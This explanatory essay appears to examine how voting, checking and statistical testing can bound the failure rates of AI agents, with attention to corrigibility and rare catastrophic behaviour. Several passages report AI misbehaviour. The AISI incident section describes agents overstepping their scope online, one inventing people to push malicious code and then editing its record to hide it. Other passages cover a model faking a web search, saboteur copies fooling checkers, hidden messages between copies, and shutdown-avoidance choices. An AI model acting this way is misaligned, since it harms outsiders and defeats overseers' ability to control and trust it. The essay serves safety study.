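The algebra test shows an advantage of checkers over a vote among writers. If three copies had all faced the insistent user and a majority had decided, the failure rate would have risen from 62% to about 68%. The checkers saw only the problem and the final answer, so they never faced the pressure that misled the writer. This kept the dangerous part of the input away from the copies making the decision, as unopened attachments do in meta-execution. In the password test, the checkers read the attack, which could in principle have been written to mislead them too.

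### Where the estimates break down

Watts and Sokol also estimated how much computation it would take to reach failure rates far below any they measured. Reaching one failure in a trillion on the algebra task would take 50 times as much computation as a single answer by the simple estimate, and 109 times as much by the second. For the password, the figures are 41 and 160. The gap between the estimates widens as the target gets stricter, because the most convincing bad answers make up a growing share of what gets through.

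Neither estimate can account for an answer that wasn't in the sample. Suppose that one algebra answer in a thousand is wrong but so persuasive that 95% of checkers approve it. A sample of 100 answers would miss it 90% of the time. No choice of n and j could push the failure rate much below 0.26%, because a threshold high enough to exclude this answer would exclude the right ones first. The predicted rate of one in a trillion would be too low by a factor of more than two billion.

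Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate falls exponentially with the amount of computation in the long run, but only if the answer that checkers approve most often is a safe one. They concede that nobody can fully guarantee this condition when there are astronomically many possible answers.

Another weakness is that the program keeps generating answers until one passes, whereas Kalai and colleagues' consensus sampling abstains after a set number of rejections. If the writer always fails on a particular input, the program will eventually return a bad answer. With the approval rates from the algebra task and a threshold of three out of six, each bad answer has an 11% chance of passing. A limit of three attempts would reduce the failure rate on such an input from 100% to about 29%, but the program would sometimes return nothing.

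### Exponential and polynomial gains

Computer scientist Boaz Barak contrasted voting with scaling in general terms in a comment on Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023). If a randomised algorithm gives the right answer at least two thirds of the time on every input, running it repeatedly and taking the most common answer makes errors exponentially rarer. In his example, the error rate after M runs is roughly e^(−M/10), so every 23 extra runs make errors ten times rarer. Error-correcting codes for noisy communication work similarly, and such methods help engineers build systems that work 99.999% of the time.

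Making neural networks larger had brought much slower gains. According to Barak, using M times as much computation divides the error rate by only M^α, where α is below 1. If α is one half, making errors ten times rarer takes a hundred times as much computation, and going from one error in a hundred to one in a million takes a hundred million times as much. He therefore expected models to do things 10 or 100 times more impressive before they did their existing tasks with 99.9% reliability. He also knew of no way to get the exponential gain by spending more computation on each answer.

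Another participant replied that people are also unreliable, but reach high reliability by consulting each other, checking their work and putting more effort into important decisions. They suggested that AI systems might do the same. The million-step run supports this for one kind of task. Its error rate fell by a factor of at least several hundred with about three times as many calls, whereas a reduction by a factor of M^α, with α below 1, would have been less than threefold.

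The other results are less encouraging. Repeated checking reduced failures by a factor of four on the algebra task, for 6.6 times the cost, and by a factor of about seven on the password task, for 10.8 times the cost. Both correspond to an α of about 0.7 or 0.8, which is no better than the slow gains Barak described. Watts and Sokol chose settings that would leave enough failures to count, so larger groups of checkers may do much better, but the exponential part of their curve is an extrapolation.

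*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) shows why repetition sometimes achieves little. It separates the chance that a good answer appears at all from the chance that the system recognises it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the small model GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% in one attempt. At least one of eight attempts was right on 79.0% of the problems, and a system of critics and pairwise comparisons selected a right answer often enough to solve 76.4%. Better selection could not have raised the score above 79.0%, because all eight attempts failed on the remaining problems.

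Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove, using an example much like Christiano's, that drawing more answers can't help a system that has no information about which of them is bad. But if comparisons favour the good answer even slightly, repeating them helps. When a comparison picks the better answer with probability 1/2 + σ and repeated comparisons are independent, a majority of r comparisons is wrong with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). This bound falls exponentially as r grows, but a small σ still requires many comparisons. In one test, σ was only 0.04, and giving the judge more information about the code raised it to 0.09. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% by this formula would take about 1,440 comparisons in the first case and about 280 in the second. If a judge prefers worse answers, repetition makes its majority verdict more likely to be wrong.

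Barak's argument depends on the words "on every input". If the right answer has a clear lead on every input, the failure rate of a vote falls exponentially with the number of copies. If some inputs favour a wrong answer, the failure rate eventually levels off, as in the earlier calculations. In an intermediate case, the right answer's lead on some inputs can be anything from zero upward, with all small leads equally common. Averaged over these inputs, the failure rate of a vote among M copies falls only in proportion to 1/√M, because there are always some inputs on which M votes are too few to reveal the lead. Four times as many votes then only halve the failure rate, so the improvement from voting is polynomial, with an α of one half.

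### What carries over to corrigibility

The calculations about independent votes don't depend on what counts as a failure. If a copy turns against its operator by chance once in a million calls, and the copies answer separately, a rule that requires a lead of two votes would reduce the failure rate to about one in a trillion. A single copy that turns has one vote and can't influence the others, so the capture probability q is zero for steps with a single right answer, such as whether a line in a log file contains a certain address.

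Meyerson and colleagues also claim that the method is safer, because copies that each see only one small step are easier to monitor and have less opportunity to conspire, and because the work needs only small models. The puzzle's rigid format makes conspiring harder, since a list of 20 numbers, unlike a report in ordinary language, leaves almost no room for a hidden message to the next copy. The experiment also gave every copy the correct strategy in advance, so the copies never had to decide what to do, and that decision is where a saboteur would have the most influence.

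Discarding answers that are suspiciously long or badly formatted is unlikely to carry over to corrigibility. Those flaws are signs of confusion, and a copy that is optimizing to get its answer accepted will keep it short and well formatted.

The approval rates in the checking experiments are also likely to be too favourable. The checkers approved a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers, even though it wasn't trying to get them approved. A saboteur would look for the bad answer most likely to be approved and could offer it every time, whereas a model that wasn't trying to deceive the checkers might produce it once in a thousand attempts. Watts and Sokol's proof allows a few bad answers to be fairly convincing, as long as some good answer is more convincing. More checkers would therefore help against a saboteur only if its most convincing bad answer were still less convincing than an honest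 one.

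## Estimating the failure rate and choosing a scheme

A builder has to start from the task to decide how many copies to use. Suppose a task takes 10,000 calls to an agent, each on an independently drawn input, a single failure ruins the task, and the builder will accept a total risk of 1%. If each call fails with probability δ, the task fails with probability 1 − (1−δ)^10,000, which stays below 1% only if δ is below about one in a million. In general, if a task takes N calls and the builder will accept a total risk T, each call can have a failure rate of about T/N.

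### Five agents and the scheme each needs

The table compares five agents on this task, assuming that a bad minority never wins a vote and that copies fail independently once the input is fixed.

| How the agent fails | ε | c | Total risk, no vote | Total risk, three copies per call | What keeps the risk below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in ten million calls on every input | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1% | Almost 0 | Nothing more |
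| Once in 10,000 calls on every input | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 63% | 0.03% | A vote among three |
| 10% of the time on 0.1% of inputs | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 63% | 24% | A vote among nine |
| Always on 0.01% of inputs | 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 63% | 63% | No vote; only making the inputs safer |
| 30% of the time on every input | 0.3 | 0.3 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | A vote among about 160, or a better agent |

The second, third and fourth agents have the same average failure rate and are equally risky without a vote, but each needs a different scheme.

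For the third agent, five copies leave a total risk of 8%, seven leave 2.7%, and nine leave 0.9%. Two rounds of three also use nine copies but leave 2.3%. Running nine copies on each of the 10,000 inputs takes 90,000 calls, although only about ten of those inputs are dangerous. If the builder could train the agent to fail on the dangerous inputs 1.8% of the time instead of 10%, three copies would be enough.

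The fourth agent needs security amplification or adversarial training. If these made it fail on its dangerous inputs 5% of the time instead of always, the total risk would still be 5%. Adding a vote among three would reduce it to 0.7%.

For the fifth agent, the figure of 160 comes from the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how often an average strays far from its expected value. If each copy fails with probability p below one half, a majority of m copies fails with probability at most

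(4p(1−p))^(m/2)

With p at 0.3, the bound on the failure rate falls to one in a million when m, the number of copies, is about 160. The bound slightly overestimates the number needed, which an exact calculation puts at 131. Where each step has a single right answer, a rule that requires a lead of 17 votes needs only about 42 votes per step on average. But about 48 members of a group of 160 would be bad, and it is hard to believe that they would never mislead the others in a discussion. An agent with p at 0.3 isn't almost always corrigible, and the builder should look for a better one.

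Voting reduces the risk less if a lone bad copy sometimes wins. For the second agent, with a capture probability q of 0.1, a vote among three leaves a failure rate of about 3 in 100,000 per call and a total risk of 26% instead of 0.03%. The builder needs four rounds of voting, or 81 copies per call, to reduce the total risk to 0.8%. If q is 0.01, two rounds with nine copies are enough. A single round is enough only if q is below about one in 300. At q = 0.1, the third agent would need five rounds, or 243 copies per call.

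A quick way to check whether three copies will do is to see whether

3(q + c)ε < T/N

The counting program has to stay within the same 1% allowance. If it produces a bad action once in a million votes, it uses up the whole allowance.

The choice of scheme depends as much on the number of calls as on the agent. On a task of 100 calls, the allowed failure rate is one in 10,000, so the second, third and fourth agents would all be reliable enough without a vote. On a task of a million calls, the allowed rate is one in 100 million, so even the first agent needs a vote, and the second needs five copies instead of three.

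### How many clean trials are enough

All this assumes that the builder knows how the agent fails. The simplest way to estimate its failure rate is to run it many times and count failures, but a good agent may never fail during testing. If it fails at rate ε, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1−ε)^n. This is about 5% when ε is 3/n and lower when ε is larger, so after n trials without a failure, the builder can be 95% confident that ε is below about 3/n.

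To show that an agent fails less than once in a million calls, the builder needs about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million trials. Even the first agent in the table, which is ten times as reliable as the task requires, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million trials.

Rehearsing the task gives the same answer. One clean rehearsal takes 10,000 calls and is still consistent with a total risk of up to 95%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 clean rehearsals, or three million calls.

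Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the statistics behind this rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies the rule to safety tests of language models. One well-known test has 520 prompts, so a result with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.57%. Such a result does little to distinguish a model that fails once in a thousand prompts, which has a 59% chance of passing all 520, from one that fails half as often, which has a 77% chance.

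Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are worthless. Suppose a model fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time. At the higher rate, it would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a result with no failures is strong evidence for the lower rate. A single failure would also favor the lower rate, but less strongly. But for rarer harms, where the higher rate is below about one in 70,000 and the lower rate is half that, even 100,000 trials with no failures can't make the lower rate twice as likely. The task of 10,000 calls requires a failure rate 14 times lower than one in 70,000.

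A test that separates good agents from bad ones more sharply needs far fewer trials. In Kaur's example, a skilled attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary clean prompts at a failure rate of one in a thousand. If the attack succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence of safety. To use such a test for corrigibility, the builder would have to know how an incorrigible agent responds to the attack, but such agents are rarely available for comparison.

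The trials also have to be independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines AI developers' reports of few or no failures. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, giving a model 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these numbers can be used as n in the formula. A million runs without a failure on one question show that the agent rarely fails on that question, but they show almost nothing about other questions. Some reports of 0% gave no number of trials, so readers can't calculate any bound from them.

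### Running the same input again

Voting can reduce the number of trials needed from three million to 5,200 if q is zero and failures are spread evenly, but the 5,200 trials can't establish that failures are spread evenly. Under those conditions, three copies are enough for an agent that fails less than once in about 1,700 calls, and the builder could establish that rate with 5,200 clean trials. However, the fourth agent in the table has a 59% chance of passing all 5,200, and no vote would make it safe.

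To tell such agents apart, the builder can draw random inputs until some cause failures, then rerun each failing input many times. The average failure rate in the reruns is an estimate of the repeat-failure probability, c. With 100 reruns of one failing input, the second agent would probably not fail again, the third would fail about ten times, and the fourth would fail every time. Finding each failing input takes about 10,000 calls, so the reruns add very little work.

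The builder needs to rerun more than one failing input, because an agent may have both random failures and inputs on which it always fails. Suppose the builder finds 30 failing inputs, and none of them causes failure every time. By the 3/n rule, inputs that always cause failure could still account for up to 10% of failures. With an average failure rate of one in 10,000, those inputs alone could bring the total risk to 9.5%. Lowering that bound to 1% would require about 300 failing inputs, which again takes three million calls to find. Repeat runs help the builder choose between schemes, but they don't reduce the number of calls needed to rule out inputs on which a vote would fail.

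Some published tests include repeat runs. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered each prompt 20 times, and another model judged whether it had refused. A single run matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three runs matched it 95% of the time. If a single run's 7.5% disagreement had been spread evenly over the prompts, three runs should have matched more than 98% of the time. The disagreement was evidently concentrated on prompts that the model refused only about half the time, and extra copies help little with those.

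Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency for 15 models on two sets of tasks. One consists of 165 general assistant tasks, such as searching the web and working with files, and the other of 26 customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted each task five times. If ŝ is its share of successes on a task, its outcome consistency is the average of

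(2ŝ − 1)²

over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on each task scores 1. An agent that succeeds half the time on each task would score 0 with enough runs, though with only five it scores about 0.2 on average by chance.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, even though the researchers turned off random sampling wherever the settings allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can attempt a task in more ways, so their results vary more from run to run.

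With many runs per task, outcome consistency C is related to c by a simple formula:

C = 1 − 4ε(1 − c)

For example, an agent that fails 40% of the time and has a consistency C of 0.5 has a repeat-failure probability c of about 0.69. High consistency can therefore be a bad sign for voting, because an agent that always fails on the same tasks is perfectly consistent. The measure is also useless when failures are rare. For an agent that fails once in 10,000 calls, C is between 0.9996 and 1 whatever the value of c.

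Rabanser and colleagues studied ordinary reliability and did not cover attacks or alignment with human values. They also excluded violations of safety rules from the overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% can still have a high average.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous inputs

An agent's answers contain more information than a count of failures. An input that didn't cause a failure in one run might have caused one with a probability of 1% or of one in a billion, and the difference matters for a large deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to predict failures that hadn't yet appeared in any test. What they call a query's elicitation probability is the same as p(x), the failure rate on one input. Their method has four steps:

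1. Estimate p(x) for each query in a test set of a few hundred or a thousand. For a specific harmful answer, the model's own word probabilities give p(x) directly. For a broader kind of behaviour, the tester samples many answers.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p(x)).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
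4. Extend the line to rarer and more dangerous queries than any in the test.

Suppose the most dangerous 1% of queries have a failure rate of at least 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous 0.1% have a rate of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The line predicts that it will shrink by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer, so the most dangerous 0.01% should fail at least 0.2% of the time, and the most dangerous 0.001% at least 1.7% of the time. The straight line is an assumption, based on a theorem that the highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three patterns.

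From this line, Jones and colleagues predict the highest failure rate on any query, the share of queries above a chosen failure rate, and the probability of at least one failure when each query gets one answer. The last is the total risk in the task of 10,000 calls, and it can be high even if no single query is very dangerous.

The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used test sets of 1,000 queries to forecast the total risk for 10,000 to 500,000 queries. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts of the highest failure rate were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time, while the simpler method's were too low 72% of the time.

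A forecast that is off by a factor of 20 is impressive for failures that nobody has seen, but it is too inaccurate to decide which scheme to use. If the forecast risk for the 10,000-call task were 1%, an error of this size would put the true risk at either 0.05% or 20%.

In another experiment, closer to corrigibility, Jones and colleagues gave a Claude model up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions. Some answers involved seeking power, avoiding a shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of how many sets would lead the model to choose such an answer were off by a factor of about 11 on average. The researchers caution that a model may act differently in open-ended work.

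They also assumed that deployment brings the same kinds of queries as testing, and they never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that the method usually overestimates the risk, which is the safer mistake, but can underestimate it when the test misses a rare kind of input with a high failure rate. The fourth agent is an extreme example, because a test of 1,000 inputs misses all of its dangerous inputs 90% of the time. In those tests the method would have no line to extend, since the agent's failure rate on every other input is zero.

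### Estimating failures too rare to sample

In this extreme case, only the share of inputs that are dangerous is left to estimate. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a small version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their models always chose the most probable next token, so each input either always produced a given output or never did. They picked tokens that the models produced on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and tried to estimate these rates from only 65,536 model calls. To find the true rates for comparison, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight kinds of random text.

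One approach was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the rare output and then corrects the estimate for that search. Suppose a dangerous input comes up once in a million ordinary draws, and the tester changes the sampling so that it comes up once in a hundred. The tester then gives each failure a weight of 1/10,000. If 10,000 draws contain 100 failures, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million, which matches the rate in ordinary draws.

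The other approach uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and doesn't need to find a dangerous input. Wu and Hilton's best method of this kind splits the activations from each input into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real examples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. It is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

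Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the recombination method. Both did better than ordinary sampling, which would almost always have found no examples. But importance sampling, like adversarial training, fails if nobody can find a dangerous input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating how often the code occurs is easy because the codes behave like random numbers. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, argues in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* for methods that don't depend on finding bad inputs, because such methods could detect a wider range of catastrophic behaviour.

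Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the recombination step with a series of easier estimates. For instance, a one-in-a-million event can be the last of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of happening once the previous one has happened. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method did better than recombination on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. Recombination could do better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. A builder deciding whether to hold a vote should probably prefer overestimates, which waste computation on extra copies, to underestimates, which may lead the builder to skip a vote that the task needs.

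Both studies used tiny models with at most four layers and looked at a single output token. Wu and Hilton point out that the behaviour people worry about involves long texts or actions in the outside world, such as making and carrying out a plan.

With larger models, researchers have estimated the failure rate on one input at a time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a form of importance sampling that draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference between the two versions. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, and can estimate a failure rate of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It would help a builder check whether the failure rate on a particular input is low enough to use a vote.

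However, the unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a related method that gradually mixes a small model with an unsafe one. A commenter objected that if the original model's rare insult is "buffoon" and the unsafe model's usual insult is "numbskull", the mixture will produce "numbskull" more and more often, which doesn't help estimate how often the original produces "buffoon". The estimate could then be far too low. Similarly, an agent altered to be openly destructive might be a poor guide to how the original would quietly deceive its operator.

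### Measured rates of misbehaviour

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an *Incident Report* on seven models that made 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge in July. In 10 of these attempts (8%), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

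Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21% of its 43 attempts), and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3% of its 35). The other five models had no such incidents in 44 runs, which is consistent with a rate of up to about 7%.

These figures can't serve as estimates of ε in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and not told them to leave outsiders alone. Some prompts contained a mistake that led the agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope, though some agents misbehaved even without it. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used. AISI couldn't tell whether the agents always understood that their actions were real.

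The figures also refer to whole runs, not single calls. If each run had consisted of 1,000 calls that failed independently, a rate of 8% per run would mean slightly less than one failure in 10,000 calls, about the same as for the three middle agents in the table. But the incidents were mostly connected, and the difficulty of one particular challenge seems to have made them more likely. If Mythos 5 really had a 21% chance of misbehaving on this challenge, a vote among three independent runs would reduce it only to about 11%, even if a lone bad copy never won the vote.

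*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), offers better estimates for ordinary use. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, and had a new model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after the model's release. Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled simulated conversations as tests at a rate much closer to the rate for real ones.

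Most of the predictions came within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst prediction was for how often GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information, a mild form of deception. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. In a task of 10,000 calls where one such deception spoils the result, the predicted rate gives a 16% risk of failure, while the actual rate gives 97%. The researchers suspect that the error came mainly from differences between their test system and the real one, and they have since corrected those differences.

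Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. Even if a simulation of a million conversations showed no failures, the total risk for the task of 10,000 calls could still be as high as 3%, three times what the builder was willing to accept.
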